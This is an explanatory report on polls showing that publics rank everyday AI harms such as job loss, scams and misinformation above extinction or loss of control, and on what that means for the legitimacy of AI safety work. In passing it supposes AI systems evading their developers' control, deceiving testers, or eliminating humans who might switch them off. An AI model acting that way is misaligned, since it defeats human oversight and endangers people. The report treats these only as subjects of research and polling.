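# Why publics rank everyday AI harms above catastrophic risk, and what follows for the legitimacy of AI safety work

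## What do "everyday harm", "catastrophic risk" and "legitimacy" mean here?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, pollsters have regularly asked the public which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most. People usually rank job loss, misinformation, scams and harm to children above human extinction or a loss of human control over AI, although by late 2026 most Americans also say that a threat to human survival concerns them. Much AI safety research is about the dangers that the public ranks low. Researchers study how advanced AI could cause mass death or escape control, and companies and governments have begun to act on their warnings. This raises the factual question of why people rank the risks this way, and the political question of whether work on a danger that most people rank low can have democratic legitimacy. Pollsters, researchers and legislators use the key terms in different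 senses, so this section defines them first.

### Harm people meet, and harm on the scale of a society

*Everyday harm* is damage from AI that people already encounter or expect soon. One example is a phone scam in which a father hears a synthetic copy of his daughter's voice asking for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, finds ample documentation of AI-assisted scams and fraud but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Job loss is another everyday harm, though much of the damage still lies ahead. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 71 per cent of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. "Everyday" refers to how familiar a harm is, and such a harm can still be severe for the person who loses a livelihood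 or their life's savings.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes death or disruption on the scale of a society or of humanity. A small group might use an AI model's advice to make and release a pathogen that starts a pandemic, or an AI system might escape its developers' control and take over the computers that run power grids and banks. *Extinction risk* is the part of catastrophic risk in which no humans survive. Specialists often speak instead of *existential risk*, which also includes any other outcome from which humanity could never recover its potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove.

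Definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely in scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, uses the word for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, applies it to any incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, some 16 million times the law's threshold of 50. A voter who supports a law on "catastrophic risk" may therefore be asking for protection against something the size of a bad train crash. This report uses the larger, society-wide sense, except when discussing the law itself.

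### Where the line blurs

Everyday and catastrophic harms share the same kinds of causes. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those from AI's spread through society). Malicious use ranges from fraud to biological weapons, and malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control.

Misuse can be catastrophic even when the AI does exactly what its user wants, as in the pathogen example. California's legislators listed misuse and loss of control separately in their definition, which covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and also a model that evades its developer's control. Someone can consistently find the idea of a machine uprising absurd and still fear terrorists with a capable model, and a pollster who asks only about AI "taking over" will miss that fear.

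Small harms may also add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates a *decisive* path to existential catastrophe from an *accumulative* one. On the decisive path, a single abrupt and enormous event causes the catastrophe. The stock example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies are usable material. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

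Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made sensible public argument nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices at will, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Most of these, on their own, are everyday harms. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe any official source turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

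Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This reply is only half convincing. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can travel, but societies came through it, and an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be final. That version is easier to accept, and it is enough to make everyday harm and catastrophic risk harder to separate.

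There may not even have to be a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks the probability of an existential outcome into two parts, which in simplified notation look like this:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

E is the permanent loss and C is an acute catastrophe. The product covers disasters from which humanity never recovers, and the remaining term covers a gradual loss of human agency without any disaster. The identity supplies no numbers, but it shows that even if a government prevented every acute catastrophe, the gradual loss could still happen.

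In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe how harm might accumulate for a single chatbot user. The user repeatedly asks whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over successive sessions the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. They present this as a scenario to investigate, not a finding. They also don't treat sudden and accumulated harm as mutually exclusive, because a slow build-up can contribute to a later catastrophe. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes accumulated harm because it counts only damage from a single incident.

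So a person who ranks job loss above extinction may be ranking a possible cause above its possible effect. The two labels are still worth keeping. Kasirzadeh grants that some social harms have no existential implications, and survey respondents seem to tell the two kinds apart. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together. The ratings of existential risks and of immediate risks fell into separate groups.

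### Five things a poll can measure

Accounts of AI polls often conflate how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be, how much it worries them, where they would rank it in a list, and how it compares with everything else they want from government. Dana, an imaginary respondent who is a nurse with two children, illustrates how much these can differ.

*Perceived likelihood* is how likely Dana thinks an outcome is. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years. Dana gives extinction through AI perhaps one chance in fifty and is certain there will be more AI scams. *Perceived severity* is how bad she thinks an outcome would be if it happened. She rates extinction ten out of ten and scams six. Survey answers can mix the two. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi used a single question about how likely AI was to cause, or be capable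 of causing, a given problem. They then realised that the answers might combine likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in the next study.

*Concern* is how worried a person says they are about one risk, rated on its own. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Dana answers "very concerned", because a one-in-fifty chance of losing her children is plenty to worry about. She is also very concerned about scams, about what chatbots do to teenagers, and about her sister's job in a call centre. A rating scale lets her give every risk the highest rating.

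A respondent's *priority ordering* appears only when she has to choose. In a *forced choice*, she picks between items instead of rating each one. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), likely voters compared approaches to governing AI two at a time (mandatory standards or no regulation, mandatory standards or a ban, a ban or no regulation), and the three results give an order of preference. A looser format limits the number of picks, as in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where respondents could select up to three likely causes of human extinction. That question orders hazards by likelihood, so a limited choice does not necessarily measure priorities.

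When Dana is asked to rank five AI harms by priority, she puts harm to children first and extinction last. She is judging by which harms will reach her family soonest and which ones somebody could fix this year, so she has not contradicted herself. Something has to come last in any ranking, and the ranking shows only the order, so extinction may be slightly or far below the fourth harm.

*Issue salience* is how high an issue ranks among all the problems people want government to deal with. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Dana picks the cost of living and then health care, so neither choice is AI.

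Salience is the easiest measure to read too much into. Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the survey question about the country's "most important problem" confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is at the moment. In Wlezien's model, a respondent names the issue with the largest product of importance and problem status, I × P. Suppose Dana gives human survival an importance of 10 and the cost of living a 6, but sees survival as barely a problem today (P = 1) and prices as a serious one (P = 5). She would name the cost of living, which scores 30 to survival's 10, although she cares more about survival. A future danger is therefore at a heavy disadvantage on this measure, however much people care about it. Jennings and Wlezien found with British data that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" makes little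 difference.

Asking about the future changes people's answers a great deal. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2009 experiment that gave random groups of Americans different wordings of a question. Only 1 per cent named global warming or the environment as the most important problem facing the country today, but 25 per cent did so when asked which problem would be the gravest for the world in future if nobody acted to prevent it.

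Real voters show a gap much like Dana's. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, in which 27 per cent thought AI likely to cause human extinction and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. These figures don't show that voters "don't care", because they measure perceived likelihood and salience rather than concern.

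### Legitimacy, and the work that needs it

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to act, which none of the five measures settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the descriptive question of whether people do accept an authority from the normative question of whether they ought to. The sociologist Max Weber used the word in the descriptive sense. For him, a regime is legitimate if those who live under it believe in it, and researchers can find out whether they do. The answers to the two questions can differ. Most citizens may resent a tax that an elected parliament passed by the proper procedure, and some dictators have been popular.

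*Democratic legitimacy* is used here in a normative sense. It is the right of a decision or institution to be accepted by the people it binds, because of how it got its authority, how its makers arrived at it, or who controls it. A *mandate*, meaning authorisation by the public or its representatives to act on a matter, is one possible source of that right. People's beliefs still matter. The theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. On that view, polls are evidence about whether power is legitimate, but they don't settle the question. Which beliefs to consult is also a question, since people's *considered judgement*, the view they hold after receiving balanced information and discussing it with others, may differ from what they tell a pollster.

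Legitimacy is also separate from being right. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is still illegitimate. By similar reasoning, a perfectly accurate estimate of extinction risk would not give a researcher the right to command anyone.

How much this matters depends on which of four kinds of catastrophic-risk work is involved. *Private research* is the least demanding. A university group or a charity that studies how AI models deceive their testers spends its funders' money and gives orders to no one. It needs willing funders and, like any research, must respect the law and research ethics.

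*Company policy* includes safety frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Directors and owners can authorise a framework, but the risks it allows may fall on people who have never dealt with the company. *Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, applies the standard to all forms of governance, including states, international agencies and municipalities. It is an open question whether a company that decides what risks strangers will face belongs on that list.

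*Publicly funded programmes* spend taxpayers' money, so they need to be accountable to elected representatives for their budgets. The *International AI Safety Report* is one example. World leaders called for an evidence base like this at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat.

*Binding law* compels people who may disagree with it, so it needs the authority of a legislature. Under SB 53, AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and comply with it. Developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The state can enforce these duties with civil penalties.

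In practice the four overlap. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, then made the practice compulsory. They also required each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". So a test that a private laboratory devised can acquire legal weight even though no voter or official chose it.

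## What do people rank first when asked about AI, and does it depend on the question?

The legitimacy question is pressing only if people do put everyday harms first. Pollsters have tested this in several ways, and the results vary more than the usual summary suggests. In a late 2025 survey, 27 per cent of Americans worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. In another, from September 2026, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Opinion may have shifted in those ten months, but the pollsters also asked very different questions.

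### Marking fears on a list

The largest survey is from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, at 64 per cent, followed by cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI until they can no longer think for themselves, at 56 per cent, and misinformation, at 52 per cent. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

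These percentages include even slight concern, because Anthropic counted the top four of the five boxes as "worried". The 64 per cent worried about jobs therefore includes people who are only slightly uneasy. Respondents could also flag as many harms as they liked, so someone who flagged both job loss and rogue AI counts once for each, even if rogue AI worries them far more.

The gap between first and last is still 37 points, and the national margin of sampling error is 0.6 points. A bigger worry is who answers online polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes every poll that uses an opt-in panel, which anybody can join. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. YouGov's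 panel is opt-in, but people who click at random pull every item towards the same level, which would shrink a gap like Anthropic's rather than create one.

Job loss led in every state, from 57 per cent in Mississippi to 71 per cent in Iowa, and among both Democrats and Republicans. The survey gives little support for the idea that people fear what has already happened to them. Only about a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, and people who use AI at work every day worried less about job loss (54 per cent) than people who don't use AI at all (70 per cent). The leading fears are still about familiar kinds of harm, as Anthropic points out, since automation threatened jobs and social media spread falsehoods long before chatbots.

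Lower down the list, respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". So they ranked human misuse of AI above AI acting on its own, though some misuse would also be catastrophic.

Anthropic has a stake in how the public sees AI, though it is hard to say which way that would bias the results. The company sells automation, so job loss is an awkward top fear for it, and it wants mandatory safety testing of advanced models, so the last-place ranking of rogue AI is awkward too.

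Giving respondents a list of harms suggests to them what to fear. YouGov avoided this in the United Kingdom by using an AI interviewer that let people answer in their own words. Among those interviewed, 32 per cent raised misuse and other harms, and 26 per cent raised ethics, fairness and social impact. One man aged between 35 and 44 raised both an everyday fear and a catastrophic one without prompting. He described how somebody could fake a child's voice to alarm a parent, then added that he was also concerned about a loss of control.

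### Rating each fear separately

*What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. reports a smaller study with finer ratings. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, recruited 403 Americans in October 2025 and had them rate 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence came thirteenth. The survey described it to respondents as a hypothetical AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially in ways that harm humanity.

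Superintelligence ranked thirteenth out of 16, but its average was still above 2, which stood for "somewhat concerned", as was the average for every other item except the suffering of AI systems themselves. The averages are fairly close together, and many neighbouring items have overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true averages), so their exact ranks mean little. Only the top three items are clearly above the bottom twelve. The results therefore support the claim that these Americans were more concerned about misinformation than about superintelligence, but give much weaker support for ranking superintelligence thirteenth rather than eleventh.

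Overlap is, however, a stricter test than it looks. Suppose the answers to each item have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible on a scale like this. With 403 people, each average then has a margin of about 0.12 either way, and two intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are roughly 0.23 apart. But the same people rated every item, and their ratings of any two items correlated at 0.48 on average. That brings the margin on the *difference* between two items down to about 0.12:

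1.96 × 1.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.48)) ÷ √403 ≈ 0.12

So a gap of 0.15 between two concerns could be real even though their intervals overlap.

The order of the items is a bigger problem for the usual claim than the statistics are. Authoritarian control, described in the study as surveillance and suppression "on a massive scale", came third, though it is hardly an everyday harm for most Americans. Concentration of power came fifth, autonomous weapons sixth, and the gradual handing over of control to AI seventh. All four ranked above plagiarism, discrimination and inequality. Two of the most ordinary items on the list, low-quality AI content and relationships with chatbots, ranked below superintelligence. Respondents ranked superintelligence low but several other society-wide dangers high, so they did not sort the harms by scale.

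Fuller explanations didn't change the ratings much either. A random half of the respondents read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence concluded with the possible end of all life on Earth. The longer descriptions raised the average rating across the 16 items by 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

People who worried about one harm also tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. Both results can hold because a strong general level of worry leaves room for smaller clusters. But much of a rating reflects how anxious someone is about AI in general, so the average rating for one harm is a poor guide to what people would rank first.

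A YouGov survey of 2,177 US adult citizens, conducted from 18 February to 1 March 2026, found a wider gap. Forty-one per cent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effects on privacy. Respondents who had worked in the technology industry gave nearly the same answers, at 43 per cent for the end of humanity and 86 per cent for misinformation.

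YouGov asked about technology in general, so some of the 41 per cent may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The wording of the questions probably also explains part of the twofold gap. Being worried about technology's effects on misinformation only requires believing that it has some, which the question presupposes, whereas being worried that a technology will end the human race means worrying about an event that people may not expect at all.

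### What moves people to act

Rating scales let people call everything worrying, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made them choose in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

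The method, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, is a repeated forced choice. Dana, the imaginary nurse, would see four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and choose the most compelling and the least compelling. She would do this 15 times with a fresh set of four. In its simplest form, the score of a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

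With these numbers, each message appears about 3,500 times. If respondents pick a message as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 700 times, it scores 500 ÷ 3,500, or about 0.14. A message picked equally often as best and worst scores zero. MaxDiff separates items that would all get a 4 out of 5 on a rating scale, which is why market researchers like it. But every "best" comes with a "worst", so some messages must end up below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

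Messages about jobs were the most persuasive on average, and messages about children also did well, and more consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly persuasive. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. As in the Clearer Thinking ratings, messages about a catastrophic danger that involves human misuse did better than messages about some everyday harms.

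Three messages are a weak basis for judging a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that left the speaker unsure of what was real, lowered the average score for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. Different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few messages, but they overstate the result in their abstract by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In their own breakdown, it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

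More importantly, the test measures what moves people to act, which is different from what they fear. Dana may be horrified by the thought of extinction but see no use in a petition against it, yet sign one to protect children from chatbots because she thinks her representative could act on it by the summer. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

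Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper argues for a campaign that mobilises people around everyday harms to win safety rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no reason to want it to rank low, but the result suits the strategy they recommend.

### AI against everything else

The Argument, a US magazine, polled voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, which Jain discusses, 27 per cent of voters thought AI likely to cause extinction, and 6 per cent put AI in their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI in their top two.

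Voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity seem hardly any more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. In the published figures, 27 per cent of voters expect extinction, and 25 per cent expect it but do not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who do both, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expect extinction. Among the remaining 73 per cent of voters, between 5 and 6 per cent put AI in their top two, which is about 4 per cent of all voters. These rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

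Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, also found that AI ranked low, 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

Such figures can't show that the public puts everyday harms above extinction, although people often cite them as evidence of this. A voter who leaves AI out of their top two issues has left out deepfakes and chatbots as well as extinction. The Pew Research Center's finding that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs comes from the same month, and that expectation didn't make AI a leading issue either. Everyday harms may have an advantage that isn't visible in the figures, because a voter who fears for their job can choose "the economy", while a voter who fears extinction rarely has an equivalent option. But that is a guess about what voters mean by their answers.

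### Polls that point the other way

The highest recent figure for catastrophic concern is 73 per cent, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September. The question, which Roser reproduces in full, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, so Roser's objection to opt-in panels doesn't apply.

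For comparison, Trippenbach and colleagues cite an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. The polls come from different pollsters and different years, but when people are simply asked whether they are concerned, roughly as many can evidently say yes about human survival as about jobs.

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, YouGov's 41 and Anthropic's 27 came from different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI specifically "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked whether a technology "will cause" the end of the human race. Anthropic's respondents had to flag rogue AI as a personal concern from a list of 20 harms. The surveys also differed in sample, date and method of contact, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gaps.

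The word "could" surely matters, because a person who puts the odds at one in a thousand can still be concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* also used "could", reporting that 83 per cent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to show that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That reading is fair if "a risk" can be tiny, but it does not mean that most Americans expect a disaster.

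Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52 per cent picked humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent picked autonomous AI agents doing so. Both options were about harm to humanity, so the result doesn't show that people rank everyday harms first, though it is sometimes read that way. The Quinnipiac and Anthropic surveys used different kinds of sample and different formats, and in both, people feared the humans using AI more than the AI itself.

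An older survey challenges the premise most directly. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September 2023. They preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" over "weaker known near term threats" by 46 per cent to 22. *Vast Majority of US voters* reports the institute's poll of another 1,132 registered voters, taken after President Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn. In that poll, 71 per cent thought it most important to restrict AI's potentially dangerous capabilities, while 15 per cent preferred to expand access and lower prices.

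Neither question fairly compares everyday harm with catastrophic harm. The September wording presents the near-term threats as the weaker ones. A respondent who thinks that what chatbots do to teenagers is both near-term and serious has no answer to choose, and nearly a third of voters picked neither option. The later question sets danger against cheap access, so it leaves out job loss and scams. The September result does show that more people will put the less familiar danger first once they accept that it is the more powerful one.

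These polls also come from an organisation, the AI Policy Institute, that describes its purpose as advocating oversight to mitigate potential catastrophic risks from AI. It planned from the start to focus on catastrophe, at a time when public debate was mostly about jobs. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization". Its advocacy is a reason to read the wording of its questions closely, though it doesn't make its figures wrong.

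A question can even use the word "priority" without asking people to rank anything. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed. They could agree without ranking AI above any other concern, since there can be any number of global priorities. Many of those who disagreed did compare AI with other threats, which they argued were more imminent. AI Impacts notes that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, may have an agenda too.

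### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

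Concern about relationships depends so much on the question's wording that a campaigner could accurately quote either of two different results. AI relationships came second from bottom in the Clearer Thinking study, but that question was about bonds between humans and AI companions, which most respondents presumably don't have. Seismic asked about disruption to the human relationships that everybody has.

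Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60 per cent of respondents in various polls, including Seismic's own, are concerned about loss-of-control scenarios. This is about the same as the share concerned about jobs and relationships. They say little about this result, although it weakens their argument that the public is unmoved by such dangers. The finding that extinction messages fail to mobilise people is consistent with widespread concern about losing control.

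The broadest survey, by the British research firm Public First, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is far more than the 6 per cent in The Argument's poll, but the two polls differed in the question they asked as well as the countries they covered. Yeager and colleagues found, in the case of global warming, that people name distant dangers much more readily when asked about the future.

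Loss of human control was among the most common fears in the Public First survey, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people everywhere put such dangers last. But GZERO Media reports the fears for all 15 countries combined, so we can't tell whether Nigerians or Indonesians rank them differently from Canadians. AI Impacts also lists Public First among the pollsters that may have an agenda.

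Countries differ in how they feel about AI overall. In the Public First survey, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to improve society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the most negative. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, also finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans and Britons, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) places Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic. Western countries also differ from one another, as YouGov's nine-country *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports. In most of the nine, majorities expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

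None of this shows which harm people rank first, because people in either a hopeful or a gloomy country could put loss of control above job loss. Wording also affects answers internationally. Policy Magazine's *The World is Worried About AI* reports an Ipsos survey in which 51 per cent of respondents had confidence in "narrow" AI such as translation and spam filters, but confidence fell when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence".

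### Which version of the claim survives

| Format | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and rate harms from a list of 20 | Anthropic, 51,993 people in the US, Nov–Dec 2025 | Job loss first (64%); rogue AI last (27%) |
| Rate 16 AI concerns one by one | Travis M., 403 Americans, Oct 2025 | Misinformation first; superintelligence 13th |
| Rate concerns about technology in general | YouGov, 2,177 US citizens, Feb–Mar 2026 | Misinformation 84%; end of the human race 41% |
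| Rate concern about human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, Sept 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Choose between two dangers to humanity | Quinnipiac University Poll, same poll | Human misuse 52%; autonomous agents 33% |
| Choose between messages that might prompt action | Trippenbach and colleagues, 1,063 Americans, Oct 2025 | Jobs first; existential risk last of six themes |
| Choose which threats to focus on | AI Policy Institute, 1,118 US voters, Sept 2023 | Powerful unknown threats 46%; weaker near-term ones 22% |
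| Name the top two political issues | Jain, 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | AI 6%, though 27% think extinction likely |
| Name top concerns for the next five years | GZERO Media, over 18,000 people in 15 countries, 2026 | AI just over a third; loss of control among the commonest AI fears |

The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim that publics rank everyday AI harms above catastrophic risk. When Americans compare a rogue superintelligence or human extinction with a range of other AI harms, they rank it at or near the bottom, and they worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. AI as a whole also ranks low among the issues American voters care about most.

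People rank extinction by AI low, but most Americans express concern about it when a pollster asks directly. Extinction is also only one of several catastrophic risks, and others sometimes rank above everyday harms. Authoritarian control ranks above job loss in one study, and weapons of mass destruction rank above inequality in another. Fear of losing control of AI is also widespread outside the United States.

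None of these pollsters asked people, in neutral words, whether the next million dollars of public money should go towards preventing everyday harm or preventing extinction. The AI Policy Institute came closest, but it labelled one side as weaker in the question itself. The claim that the public gives extinction risk a low priority is therefore an inference from what people fear, what would get them to sign a petition and which issues they name first. The inference is reasonable for the United States, but people usually state it more confidently than the evidence warrants.

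## Do people think an AI catastrophe unlikely, less bad or less pressing?

Someone who ranks extinction by AI below job loss may think extinction is unlikely, not much worse than other harms, or less pressing than the troubles people have now. The reason matters for the legitimacy of safety work. Beliefs about likelihood are factual, and new evidence could change them. But if someone wants to help people who are suffering today before guarding against a future danger, that is a value judgement, and scientific expertise gives nobody a special right to overrule it.

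### Less likely, but about as significant

Three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 come closest to separating the first two reasons. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for each before collecting data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800.

In the third experiment, all respondents rated AI's existential risks, its immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job loss) and its benefits on three measures. These were AI's *capability* to cause an outcome, the outcome's *likelihood* within ten years, and its *impact*, or how significant it would be if it occurred. Respondents rated existential risks well below immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact.

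At face value, people rank extinction low because they think it unlikely. The likelihood result is fairly solid, though it is partly due to the ten-year window, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 has to give a low answer. The result is also more than two years old, and expectations of everyday harm have risen since. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026.

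The impact result is harder to interpret. A "significant" impact can be good or bad, and respondents gave AI's benefits about the same impact as its risks. The scale also stops at ten, so a respondent who gives misinformation an eight can rate extinction only two points higher. Equal ratings therefore don't show that people think extinction is no worse than misinformation.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

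Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued along these lines in *Scientific American* in 2023, as did *Nature* in an editorial. If they are right, work on catastrophic risk takes attention from the problems that the public ranks higher, which is a more serious objection to that work than its unpopularity.

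Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines were about AI's existential threats, another's about its immediate harms and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in liveliness. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential threats on people's ratings.

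| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
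| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 about three or four would pass by luck even if all were false (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards.

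Only one of the seven rows about immediate risks has the minus sign that would indicate distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 misses the threshold by too little to justify dismissing the result. A better reason for doubt is that the third experiment, which had a larger sample, found a small effect in the opposite direction. But the third sample was entirely American, while half of the second was British, so some distraction among Britons remains possible.

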